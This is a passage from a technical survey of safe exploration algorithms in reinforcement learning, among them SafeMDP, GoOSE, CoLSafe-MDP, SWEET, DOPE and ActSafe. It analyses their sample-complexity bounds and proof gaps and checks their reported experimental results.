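The theorem is stated in terms of measurements, and the agent usually makes many more moves than that. Suppose the safe set is a corridor of 101 cells. Its two ends are the only expanders, they are equally uncertain, and the model treats them as unrelated. The agent starts at one end and needs 20 readings at each. Whenever the ends are equally uncertain, a reading at one leaves the other more uncertain, so the agent has to go there next. It therefore crosses the corridor at least once for every two readings, or at least 2,000 moves in total. If it took all 20 readings at one end first, it would need only 100 moves.

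Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, count moves instead of measurements. Their bound has the form of SafeMDP's bound multiplied by the diameter $D$, the number of moves between the two states farthest apart. In the corridor, $D$ is 100. The relevant distance is the one inside the safe set, as in Murali and colleagues' definition of $D$, because a safe detour can be longer than the direct route.

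### Exploring only where the task requires it

SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, even if the rover only needs to get to one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) to avoid this. A separate planner, which need not consider safety, proposes a state to visit. The agent goes there if the state is in the safe set; otherwise, GoOSE tries to certify it as safe.

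GoOSE also keeps an optimistic set of states that could still turn out to be safe and reachable, and the planner may propose only states from this set. Each uncertified state in the set gets a priority, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. GoOSE finds the highest-priority states that a single measurement at a safe state might certify. Among the safe states where such a measurement is possible, it visits the one with the widest interval, skipping any whose interval is no wider than ε. It continues until it has certified the proposed state or ruled it out. If all priorities are equal, this rule is the same as SafeMDP's.

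Turchetta and colleagues proved that GoOSE needs at most about as many measurements as SafeMDP in the worst case, whatever the priorities. The proof counts the readings at each state separately. Suppose the agent has measured state $s$ a total of $m$ times. The interval at $s$ is now no wider than it was before any of those readings, so its width $w(s)$ satisfies

$$m\,w^2(s) \le 4\beta^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_{i-1}^2(s_i) \le \frac{8\beta^2\gamma_n}{\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}.$$

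Once $m$ reaches the right-hand side divided by $\varepsilon^2$, the interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide and GoOSE stops measuring at that state. Multiplying by the number of reachable states gives the total number of measurements.

This argument holds even if the agent does not pick the widest interval. In the MVR proof, picking the widest interval ensured that the uncertainty at the measured point limited the uncertainty everywhere else, so the bound did not depend on the number of points. Here the bound counts measurements separately for each state, so the agent can visit states in any order if it skips those it already knows well enough. The robot in the corridor could finish one end before crossing to the other and keep the same guarantee. Uncertainty sampling may still work well in practice, but this bound gives no reason to prefer it to visiting the nearest unresolved expander.

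GoOSE also expands its safe set faster from the same data. If each state in a chain can be certified safe from the one before it, SafeMDP adds one state per round, while GoOSE repeats the three tests until nothing changes and adds the whole chain at once.

In 64 route-finding tasks on 16 Martian sites, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30 percent of SafeMDP's measurements and 13 percent of its travel cost. SEO, an earlier algorithm that plans routes to keep travel cost low, incurred 0.7 percent of SafeMDP's travel cost. However, SEO took about 14 times as long as GoOSE to compute each round, and it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path when one exists.

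### Safety first, reward second

Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, runs in two phases, as StageOpt does for bandits. It first expands the safe set by visiting the most uncertain expander, recording both safety and reward on the way. Then it stays inside the safe set and plans as if every reward were at its upper confidence bound. Wachi and Sui state that, after the number of moves given by their bound, the algorithm's policy is close to the best one within $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

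The proof of this second claim has a gap. It assumes that the reward is well known at every safe state, but the result it cites bounds only the total uncertainty at the states the agent visited. SNO-MDP picks its targets by how uncertain their safety is, so the reward at a certified state that it never approached could still be very uncertain when the second phase begins. The optimistic planner would probably visit such a state, but the bound doesn't include the time this takes.

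The printed confidence intervals also need a correction. They extend $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations from the mean, but the theorem behind them requires $\beta$ standard deviations. With $B=1$ and the values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ used earlier, the printed intervals would extend 2.5 standard deviations instead of the required 6.3.

Completing the safe set first can take a long time, so Wachi and Sui added an early stopping test, ES². It plans a route using low reward estimates at certified states and high estimates at states that might prove safe. If the best plan still stays among the certified states, expanding the safe set further is unnecessary. A variant, P-ES², also accounts for how likely each uncertified state is to be safe, but it loses the guarantee on reward.

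They compared these versions on a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain, scoring total reward over the whole run relative to that of an agent given full information in advance. SNO-MDP scored 0.49 without early stopping, 0.78 with ES² and 0.81 with P-ES², while SafeMDP, which ignores reward, scored 0.34. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

### Local averages instead of a Gaussian process

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, which is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. In CoLSafe-MDP, Murali and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process in SNO-MDP with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) had already made this replacement in SafeOpt, and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) added optimality guarantees and a test on a robot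 arm.

The estimator is a weighted average of the readings within a distance ρ, the bandwidth:

$$\hat g(s) = \frac{\sum_i K(\lVert s-s_i\rVert/\rho)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(\lVert s-s_i\rVert/\rho)}.$$

Murali and colleagues used a box kernel, for which $K$ is 1 within the bandwidth and 0 outside it, so the estimate is a plain average of the readings within the bandwidth. Since the states are known in advance, the algorithm can store running totals for each one. A new reading changes the totals only for states within the bandwidth, and the time this takes doesn't grow with the number of readings. The algorithm still has to update the safe set, which takes longer on a larger map.

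With $m$ readings inside the bandwidth and $|\mathcal S|$ states in total, the half-width of the confidence interval is

$$b = L\rho + \frac{R\sqrt{1+m}}{m}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|\mathcal S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+m}\Big)},$$

where $R$ is the noise level. The intervals hold for any route the agent takes, yet they contain no information-gain term. Each estimate uses only local readings, and covering all the states at once adds only a logarithm.

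The drawback is that more data doesn't remove the term $L\rho$, the bias from using readings taken up to a distance $\rho$ away. With the values from the grid experiments ($L = 0.08$, $\rho = 1$, $R = 0.04$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 400 states), the half-width is 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after 10, 0.10 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000, and it cannot fall below 0.08.

This can stop the safe set from growing. Suppose a state's true value is 0.1 above the threshold and its estimate is accurate. An agent that knew the value exactly could certify the next cell, because the value can drop by at most 0.08 between them. CoLSafe-MDP can't certify that cell from this state, however many readings it takes, because its lower bound is always less than 0.02 above the threshold. A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias, but fewer readings then count towards each estimate. Once ρ is less than the grid spacing,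 every cell needs its own readings.

### What CoLSafe-MDP visits and when it stops

CoLSafe-MDP defines an expander as a certified state with an action leading to a state that might be safe but is not yet certified. The agent goes to the expander with the widest interval, or to the state with the widest interval in the safe set if there are no expanders. Exploration ends when every interval in the safe set is at most $2\bar b$ wide, where the target $\bar b$ must be larger than $L\rho$. SafeMDP, in contrast, stops once the intervals at its expanders are narrow enough. The stricter rule helps in the second phase because the same readings and formula give the interval for the reward, so exploring until safety is well known throughout the safe set generally makes the reward well known there too.

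With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. The proof uses the same induction as SafeOpt's. Murali and colleagues also bound the length of the exploration phase. If $N$ readings are enough to reduce a state's half-width to $\bar b$, the phase ends within $D\,|\mathcal S|\,N$ moves. For the grid settings and $\bar b = 0.1$, $N$ is 97. If the whole 20-by-20 grid is safe, $D$ is 38, so the bound is about 1.5 million moves. They point out that real runs should be much shorter, because each reading also reduces uncertainty about neighbouring states.

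The proof of this limit assumes that the agent's target always has an interval wider than $2\bar b$. But CoLSafe-MDP prioritizes expanders even when their intervals are already narrow enough. Because of the bias, an expander may never certify its neighbour and so remain an expander forever. The agent could keep returning to it while a state elsewhere in the safe set stays uncertain, and exploration would never end. Skipping expanders whose intervals are narrow enough, as GoOSE does, would fix this.

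For the second phase, Murali and colleagues prove that the policy's total discounted reward is at most $2\bar b/(1-\eta)$ below the optimum, where the discount factor η is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With $\eta=0.99$ and $\bar b=0.1$, the bound is 20, compared with a highest possible total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bias keeps the bound above 16 at this bandwidth, even with unlimited data.

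The optimum here is the best policy "restricted to the safe space". One step of the proof uses a lemma by Wachi and Sui that assumes the agent has certified all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. Murali and colleagues do not prove that CoLSafe-MDP certifies this whole set, so the result is secure only if "the safe space" means the states the algorithm has certified.

### Results on grids and Martian terrain

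On random 20-by-20 grids, CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP with ES² achieved similar rewards, and neither entered an unsafe state. CoLSafe-MDP needed more rounds to expand its safe set but less computing time, because its time per run barely changed between 50 and 300 rounds, while the time for SNO-MDP with ES² rose steeply. The second test used a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe.

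| Mars terrain | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Exploration time (seconds) | 0.79 | 10.73 |
| Second-phase time (seconds) | 35.04 | 75.85 |

Murali and colleagues conclude that their algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP. But a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and they describe a sixth of them as unsafe, so either the count of 1,979 or the stated grid size must be wrong. The comparison also penalizes SNO-MDP for stopping its expansion early, which ES² does by design when more safe states seem unlikely to improve the reward. Here it seems to have stopped too early, since the final policy earned much less.

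The baseline's single violation occurred while it was expanding its safe set. This doesn't contradict the theory of Gaussian process methods, because the baseline's intervals used a hand-picked constant and Murali and colleagues had to change its published settings to reproduce the earlier results. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations, but it used the same $L$ of 0.08 as on the synthetic grids, so its guarantee applies on Mars only if the tangent of the slope changes by no more than 0.08 from one cell to the next.

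### Moves with random outcomes

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) criticizes these methods for being limited to discrete, deterministic environments and relying on Lipschitz assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the reachability and return tests to moves with random outcomes. A state passes the return test only if the agent can get back without entering an unsafe state, whatever the outcomes of its moves.

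This can shrink the safe set considerably. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 1 percent chance of slipping down the ramp into G whenever it tries to leave C. It then has no guaranteed way back from C, so it must not enter C either, and only A, B, E and F remain. To apply this test, the agent must know which outcomes are possible, and an agent that doesn't know the transitions has to learn that as well.

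## Finite environments with unknown transitions: sampling the most uncertain safe policy

A robot that doesn't know where its actions lead can't simply drive to the most uncertain safe cell, so it has to choose a whole policy. Uncertainty sampling then means running the safe policy whose outcome the model predicts least reliably. SafeMDP and its successors required every visited state to be safe, but the methods here keep the expected total cost of each episode within a budget $d$.

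### Learning an environment for any later reward

In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the data it has collected. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) requires this policy to be within ε of the best one for every reward function, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

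The data give an estimate $\hat P$ of the transition rule. Suppose the total reward predicted with $\hat P$ is within ε/2 of the true expected total for every policy and every reward function. Then the policy with the highest predicted total is within ε of the true optimum, by the same argument as for simple regret in a bandit.

RF-Express, the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, limits this error by working backwards from the last step of an episode:

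$$W_t(s,a) = \min\Big\{T,\; 15T^2\,\frac{\omega_n}{n} + \Big(1+\frac1T\Big)\sum_{s'}\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}W_{t+1}(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $n$ counts the visits to state $s$ and action $a$ at step $t$, and $\omega_n = \log(3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T/\delta)+|\mathcal S|\log(8e(n+1))$ grows slowly with $n$. The term with $1/n$ is an intrinsic reward for taking rarely tried actions. The sum adds the uncertainty of the possible next states, weighted by their probability under the model, so a poorly known state counts for little if no policy is likely to reach it.

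In each episode, RF-Express takes the action with the largest $W$ at every step. If $W_1$ is the largest $W$ at the starting state, the error of any policy under any reward is at most $3e\sqrt{W_1}+W_1$. The algorithm stops once this bound falls to ε/2.

Many earlier algorithms used an intrinsic reward proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. Ménard and colleagues add up squared errors, which shrink like $1/n$, and take the square root at the end. This reduced the number of episodes by a factor of $T$ compared with the previous best algorithm. The MVR proof does the same with the variance σ². But σ depends only on where the learner measured, while $W$ also depends on what the agent observed, because $\hat P$ determines which states seem reachable. The agent therefore can't plan its exploration in advance.

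The averaging argument from the bandit proof still works. Over $N$ episodes, the values of $W_1$ add up to at most order $T^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,\omega_N\log N$. In every episode before RF-Express stops, $W_1$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2$. The number of episodes is therefore at most

$$N = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{T^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,(|\mathcal S|+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

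Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved a lower bound of order $T^3|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ for environments whose transitions may change from step to step, so RF-Express is optimal up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $|\mathcal S|$ comes from having to prepare for every reward. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm avoids that factor when ε is small and the reward will come from a known list of moderate length.

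The constants in Ménard and colleagues' bound make it too large to be practical. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $\delta=0.05$ and ε equal to a tenth of the highest possible total reward, the bound is about $2\times10^{15}$ episodes.

A reward-free explorer can also solve constrained problems. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) explore first and then repeatedly compute the best policy for a weighted combination of the constrained quantities. They run each policy for one episode and adjust the weights based on how far its totals miss the target. The final policy picks one of these policies at random. For a fixed number of constraints, the method needs $\tilde O(T^4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, and this bound does not depend on a safety margin. But the agent explores without constraints, and the final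 policy may still miss the target by ε.

### SWEET: exploring inside a set of safe policies

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a limit $d$ on the expected cost of each exploration episode. Its framework, SWEET, scales rewards and costs so that neither totals more than 1 in any episode. The agent knows the cost of each action in each state but not the transitions. Its safe seed is a baseline policy $\pi^0$ with an expected cost of at most $d-\kappa$, for a known margin $\kappa > 0$.

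SWEET needs an error function $U(\pi)$ that bounds the model's error for policy π under every reward or cost function. If $V_c^\pi$ is the true expected cost and $\hat V_c^\pi$ the model's prediction, then $V_c^\pi \le \hat V_c^\pi + U(\pi)$. For finite environments, Huang and colleagues adapt RF-Express and set $U(\pi)=4\sqrt{\bar V(\pi)}$, where $\bar V(\pi)$ is the expected total intrinsic reward of π in the model. The intrinsic reward at each step is again proportional to $1/n$, and they truncate the expected total from each state at 1.

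Each round of this version has four steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy for one episode, starting with the baseline, and updates $\hat P$ and the visit counts.
2. It computes the safe set of policies:
$$\Pi = \begin{cases}\{\pi^0\} & \text{if } \hat V_c^{\pi^0}+U(\pi^0)\ge d-\kappa/2,\\[2pt] \{\pi : \hat V_c^{\pi}+U(\pi)\le d\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$
3. It chooses the policy in Π with the largest $U$ for the next episode.
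4. It stops if Π contains more than the baseline and the largest $U$ is at most a threshold θ.

Every policy in Π is safe as long as $U$ is a valid bound. For a budget of 0.1 and a baseline with an expected cost of 0.02, κ is 0.08. If the model predicts the baseline's cost correctly, the agent repeats the baseline until $U(\pi^0)$ is below 0.04, then considers other policies.

After exploration, the agent receives a reward function and possibly a new cost function $c^*$ and budget $d^*$. It returns the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with $\hat V_{c^*}^\pi+U(\pi)\le d^*$.

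The choice in step 3 corresponds to SafeOpt's choice of the widest confidence interval, but it may be hard to compute. The safe set is generally not convex, because $U$ is concave and appears on the smaller side of the inequality. The theorem is stated in terms of episodes and assumes the agent finds the maximum exactly.

### Why mixing policies leaves nothing out of reach

When SWEET stops, the agent has checked only that $U$ is small for policies in the safe set. A later task may require a policy that the safety constraint ruled out during exploration. The proof covers such policies by randomizing.

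Suppose a shortcut through the warehouse always ends in a collision that costs 1. The robot can toss a weighted coin before each run and take the shortcut with probability 0.08 and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost is $0.08\times1+0.92\times0.02\approx0.098$, which is within the budget of 0.1. In general, let $\pi_\gamma$ run policy π with probability γ and the baseline with probability $1-\gamma$. Its expected cost is the weighted average of the two costs. If $U$ is concave, then

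$$U(\pi_\gamma)\ge\gamma\,U(\pi)+(1-\gamma)\,U(\pi^0)\ge\gamma\,U(\pi).$$

So if $\pi_\gamma$ is in the safe set, where $U$ is at most $\theta$, then $U(\pi)\le\theta/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.08$, the uncertainty about the shortcut is at most 12.5 times the threshold.

The largest possible γ is smaller than the true costs suggest, because the safe set adds $U$ to the predicted cost. Huang and colleagues first mix with the baseline, which shows that $U(\pi)\le4\theta/\kappa$ for every policy. This limit also applies to the policy with the lowest cost, so they can use that policy in place of the baseline. Its margin is

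$$\Delta = d-\min_\pi V_c^\pi,$$

which is at least κ and may be much larger. Repeating the argument brings the limit down to about $2\theta/\Delta$. The agent never has to run or even identify the lowest-cost policy, which appears only in the proof.

SafeOpt, in contrast, can't reach a safe region surrounded by unsafe points, because each of its measurements must be safe individually. Choosing randomly between a safe speed and an unsafe one would sometimes test the unsafe one. A budget on expected cost limits only the average over the random choice. The agent can therefore try any policy, however bad, with some nonzero probability, and can reach every part of the environment that it could reach without constraints.

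The weaker constraint makes this possible. A robot that takes the shortcut in 8 percent of its runs will collide in all of that 8 percent, which is acceptable if a collision only scratches paint but not if it injures workers. Setting the budget to zero would forbid all collisions, but it would also make Δ zero, so the theorem would no longer apply.

### What safety costs in samples

For finite environments, Huang and colleagues set $\theta=\Delta\bar U/2$, where $\bar U$ is the largest error that the later task allows for any policy. Omitting the dependence on δ, their bound on the number of episodes is

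$$N=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{T|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\Delta^2\bar U^2}+\frac{T|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\kappa^2}\right).$$

If the later task has no constraint, $\bar U$ is proportional to the smaller of ε and κ. For small ε the bound is then $1/\Delta^2$ times the unconstrained one, and the baseline's margin affects only terms that don't depend on ε. (The bound has $T$ where RF-Express has $T^3$ because rewards are scaled to a total of 1.)

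If the final policy must also meet a budget, $\bar U$ has to be proportional to $\varepsilon\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin Δ that any allowed constraint can have. The best policy may use the whole budget, and its predicted cost plus $U$ would then exceed the budget. The agent can mix in some of the lowest-cost policy to get back under the budget, but this may lose up to $3\bar U/\Delta_{\min}$ in reward. This dependence on $\Delta_{\min}$ comes from requiring a strictly safe final policy, and would arise even after unconstrained exploration. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) likewise separates strict feasibility, where its algorithm plans with a reduced budget, from relaxed feasibility, where it plans with an enlarged one.

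Huang and colleagues also cover low-rank environments, where the number of states can be unlimited but $m$ features determine the transitions: $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s')$. The agent doesn't know the features, only a finite collection of candidates that includes the right ones. The intrinsic reward is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}$, where φ is the estimated feature vector and $M$ adds up the outer products of the feature vectors seen so far. This is the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, up to a constant. The bound is

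$$N=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{T^3m^4|\mathcal A|^2}{\kappa^2\Delta^2\bar U^2}+\frac{T^3m^4|\mathcal A|^2}{\kappa^4}\right).$$

Here the baseline's margin also multiplies the ε-dependent term. In each episode, the agent acts at random with probability κ/6 at up to two steps, and a smaller margin allows fewer of these random actions.

The table shows how the leading terms depend on ε and the margins. The last column gives the multiplier of $1/\varepsilon^2$ if κ, Δ and $\Delta_{\min}$ are all 0.1, with other factors omitted.

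| Environment and task | Leading term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, no constraints | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| Finite, safe exploration only | $1/(\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
| Finite, final policy also constrained | $1/(\Delta^2\Delta_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 10,000 |
| Low-rank, safe exploration only | $1/(\kappa^2\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 10,000 |
| Low-rank, final policy also constrained | $1/(\kappa^2\Delta^2\Delta_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1,000,000 |

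The paper's title is therefore accurate only if the margins count as constants. They can't be large when the budget $d$ is tight, because Δ is never larger than $d$. With a budget of 0.05, $1/\Delta^2$ is at least 400, even if some policy has zero cost.

The proof for finite environments has two gaps as well. First, its final line omits the factor of $T$ that comes from summing over the $T$ steps of an episode. Second, the lemma that $\bar V$ is concave fails for the mixed policy it uses. Suppose corridors A and B lead to the same room. Policy 1 takes A, collects nothing on the way, and collects an intrinsic reward of 1 in the room. Policy 2 takes B, collects 1 on the way, and collects nothing in the room. Both have a truncated value of 1, so concavity requires an even mix to have a value of at least 1. But the lemma represents the mix by a policy that chooses at random again in the room,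 without remembering which corridor it took. Its expected total reward is 0.5 if it takes A and 1.5 if it takes B. Truncation reduces the 1.5 to 1, so the average is 0.75.

The claim about the final policy depends on this lemma, but safety during exploration requires only that $U$ be a valid bound. Capping the intrinsic reward at $1/T$ per step, instead of truncating the totals, would make the expected total exactly linear under mixing. This seems to repair the argument, with $T^2$ in place of $T$ in the leading term.

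The repaired version might also need fewer episodes when Δ is small. A mix that runs a policy in a tenth of its episodes collects at least a tenth of that policy's expected intrinsic reward. Because $U$ depends mainly on the square root of this reward, the mix's $U$ is at least about a third of the policy's, whereas the original proof guarantees only a tenth. Using the square root would replace $1/\Delta^2$ with $1/\Delta$ for small ε, so the multiplier for safe exploration at $\Delta=0.1$ would be about 10 instead of 100.

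### Optimistic methods with a pessimistic constraint

SWEET ignores the task reward while exploring, whereas other safe methods use it from the start and aim for low cumulative regret. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presented an algorithm that satisfies the constraints during learning, with regret of order $N^{3/4}$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that this result assumes known transitions. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, doesn't require known transitions and reduces the regret to order $\sqrt N$.

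OptPess-LP adds a bonus for uncertainty to both the estimated reward and the estimated cost. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost stays within the budget. Until the baseline's own pessimistic cost is low enough, it runs the baseline. Huang and colleagues took their rule for the safe set from this algorithm. With high probability no episode exceeds the budget, and the leading term of the regret is

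$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{T^3}{\kappa}\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|N}\right),$$

where rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, so κ can be as large as $T$.

The reward bonus has to be very large to compensate for the pessimism about cost. In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, if κ is 1, $\delta=0.05$ and $N$ is a billion episodes, the bonus exceeds the highest possible reward for an action until the agent has tried it about 600 million times. OptPess-LP therefore behaves much like uncertainty sampling for most of the run, although its proof rests on optimism. Even if the baseline always takes the same path, the agent must repeat that path for about 140 million episodes before it may try anything else.

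*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in simulations, where OptPess-LP kept choosing the baseline for long stretches and its regret grew linearly. The paper's algorithm, also called DOPE, is optimistic about the transitions as well, so it may plan with any transition rule consistent with the data. Because the chosen rule could make a policy look safer than it is, DOPE adds extra pessimism to the cost estimate. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$. DOPE still runs the baseline for the first $\tilde O(|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|T^4/\kappa^2)$ episodes.

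Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on a three-state problem and on a media-streaming problem, where a base station limits its use of a fast service, averaging 20 runs of each algorithm. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint, and DOPE's regret slowed to the $\sqrt N$ rate much earlier than OptPess-LP's. An optimistic algorithm without pessimism about cost was faster still on the streaming problem, but it violated the constraint substantially.

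DOPE's regret bound implies that its average policy is within ε of the best after $\tilde O(|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|T^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2))$ episodes, in SWEET's units. A barely safe baseline thus slows DOPE at every target accuracy, whereas SWEET's leading term for finite environments depends on the larger margin Δ. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also reduces the reliance on the baseline. Its algorithm for environments with linear structure has no violations and runs the baseline in only a logarithmic number of episodes.

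Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, brought the larger margin into the regret bound too. They build on S-OPS, an algorithm that mixes policies explicitly. If $w$ is an upper bound on the cost of the policy it wants to try, and $w$ exceeds the budget, S-OPS runs the baseline with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{w-d}{w-d+\kappa}.$$

The mix then has an expected cost of at most $\lambda(d-\kappa)+(1-\lambda)w=d$. In the shortcut example, an agent that knows nothing about the shortcut can use $w=1$, because no run costs more than 1. It may therefore take the shortcut in one run out of 12 from the first episode. Under SWEET, if the shortcut begins with an action the agent has never tried, $U$ for the mix is at least $4\sqrt\gamma$. This limits the shortcut to one run in 2,500, even with perfect knowledge of the baseline.

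Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, using such mixtures to stay safe. Within $\tilde O(1/(\kappa\Delta))$ episodes it finds one with a margin of at least Δ/2, which becomes the new baseline. Its total regret, showing only the dependence on $N$ and the margins, is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\kappa\Delta}\right),$$

even if the task reward changes arbitrarily between episodes. For $\kappa=0.01$, $\Delta=0.5$ and a million episodes, this expression is 2,200, compared with 100,000 for $\sqrt N/\kappa$.

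They also proved a lower bound of the same form for every algorithm that stays within the budget in all episodes, so no such algorithm can avoid high regret when Δ is small. The lower bound doesn't cover reward-free exploration, where the agent isn't penalized for running poor policies, so whether SWEET's factor of $1/\Delta^2$ is necessary remains open.

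## Continuous environments: ActSafe and its sample bound

SWEET's theorem for finite environments relies on the agent returning to the same states, because its uncertainty about a state falls with each visit. A robot whose position and speed are real numbers almost never visits the same state twice. It needs a model, such as a Gaussian process, that applies what it learns in one state to similar states.

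ActSafe (As et al.) models the robot's dynamics with Gaussian processes and, in each episode, runs the safe policy whose trajectory is most uncertain. This is the most direct transfer of uncertainty sampling from bandits to continuous safe reinforcement learning. Its bound on the number of episodes can be compared with the bandit rate.

The environment has the form

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + w_t,$$

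where $f$ is unknown and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ in each of the $d_s$ state variables. A separate Gaussian process predicts each variable of the next state, so μ and σ are now vectors with $d_s$ entries. The length $\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert$ measures the total uncertainty about what happens after action $a$ in state $s$.

### OPAX: exploration without constraints

ActSafe builds on OPAX, an algorithm without safety constraints that Sukhija, Treven and colleagues introduced in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023). The aim is to learn the dynamics well enough everywhere that the agent can later plan for any task. Ideally, the agent would run the policy whose trajectory reveals the most information about $f$. That quantity is hard to compute, so OPAX maximizes the expected value of an upper bound on it:

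$$\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d_s}\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{n-1,j}^2(s_t,a_t)}{\lambda^2}\Big).$$

Each term in the sum is the information from a single measurement, as in the bandit proof. But σ stays fixed during an episode, so the sum counts each repeated measurement as if it were the first. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and a robot with one state variable can either spend ten steps at a spot with variance 1 or pass through ten unrelated spots with variance 0.5. The sum is 3.5 for standing still and 2.0 for the route, so OPAX would stand still. But the robot would gain only 1.2 by standing still, compared with 2.0 by taking the route.

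The agent also has to predict where a policy will lead before it knows the dynamics. OPAX chooses the policy together with a function η, with values between −1 and 1, that shifts each predicted next state within its confidence interval:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \mu_{n-1}(\hat s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\sigma_{n-1}(\hat s_t,a_t)\,\eta(\hat s_t)+w_t.$$

If a ramp might lead to an unexplored room, the planner assumes it does. The robot then either reaches the room and learns about it, or ends up elsewhere and learns about the ramp. GP-UCB uses the same kind of optimism, but about reward instead of information.

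Sukhija and colleagues proved that after N episodes, for any policy the agent might run, the expected largest variance along its trajectory is at most of order $\beta T^{3/2}\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$. In MVR, the largest variance shrinks much faster, like $\gamma_N/N$. The slower rate also affects their guarantee for later tasks, which requires about $T^{11}\beta^6\gamma/\varepsilon^4$ episodes to plan a new task to within ε, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by at least 16.

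These bounds require Gaussian noise. For other noise with similarly light tails, β becomes $\beta^T$, where T is the number of steps in an episode, because small differences between trajectories can grow exponentially with T. With β = 6.3 and T = 10, $\beta^T$ is about $10^8$.

In simulations ranging from a pendulum to a robot arm with four blocks and 58 state variables, seeking out uncertain states gave much better models for later tasks than acting at random. Planners that used only the mean prediction μ did about as well as optimistic planners on most tasks, so optimism seems more important for the proof than in practice.

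### Certifying policies instead of points

ActSafe adds a safe set of policies. Let $\mathcal M_n$ be the set of plausible models, which contains every function that has stayed within the confidence intervals in all episodes so far. Write $J_c(\pi,f)$ for the expected total cost of policy π if the dynamics are $f$, and $J_c(\pi)$ for its cost under the true dynamics. The worst plausible cost is

$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal M_n} J_c(\pi,f).$$

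SafeOpt certified a point if it was close enough to a safe one, and ActSafe does the same with policies:

$$S_n = S_{n-1}\cup\{\pi : P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d \text{ for some } \pi'\in S_{n-1}\}.$$

The distance $D$ limits how much the cost can rise when the agent switches from π′ to π. If $e_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions in state $s_t$, then

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(L_c\,e_t+T\,C_{\max}\,\frac{L_f\,e_t}{\lambda}\Big)\right].$$

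Here $L_c$ and $L_f$ are Lipschitz constants for the cost and the dynamics, and $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step. The term with $L_c$ covers the immediate change in cost. The other term covers the costs of reaching a different next state, which can affect the rest of the episode. ActSafe also caps both terms, since neither change can be arbitrarily large.

Safety follows by the same induction as for SafeOpt. If π′ is safe and the true dynamics are in $\mathcal M_n$, then

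$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d.$$

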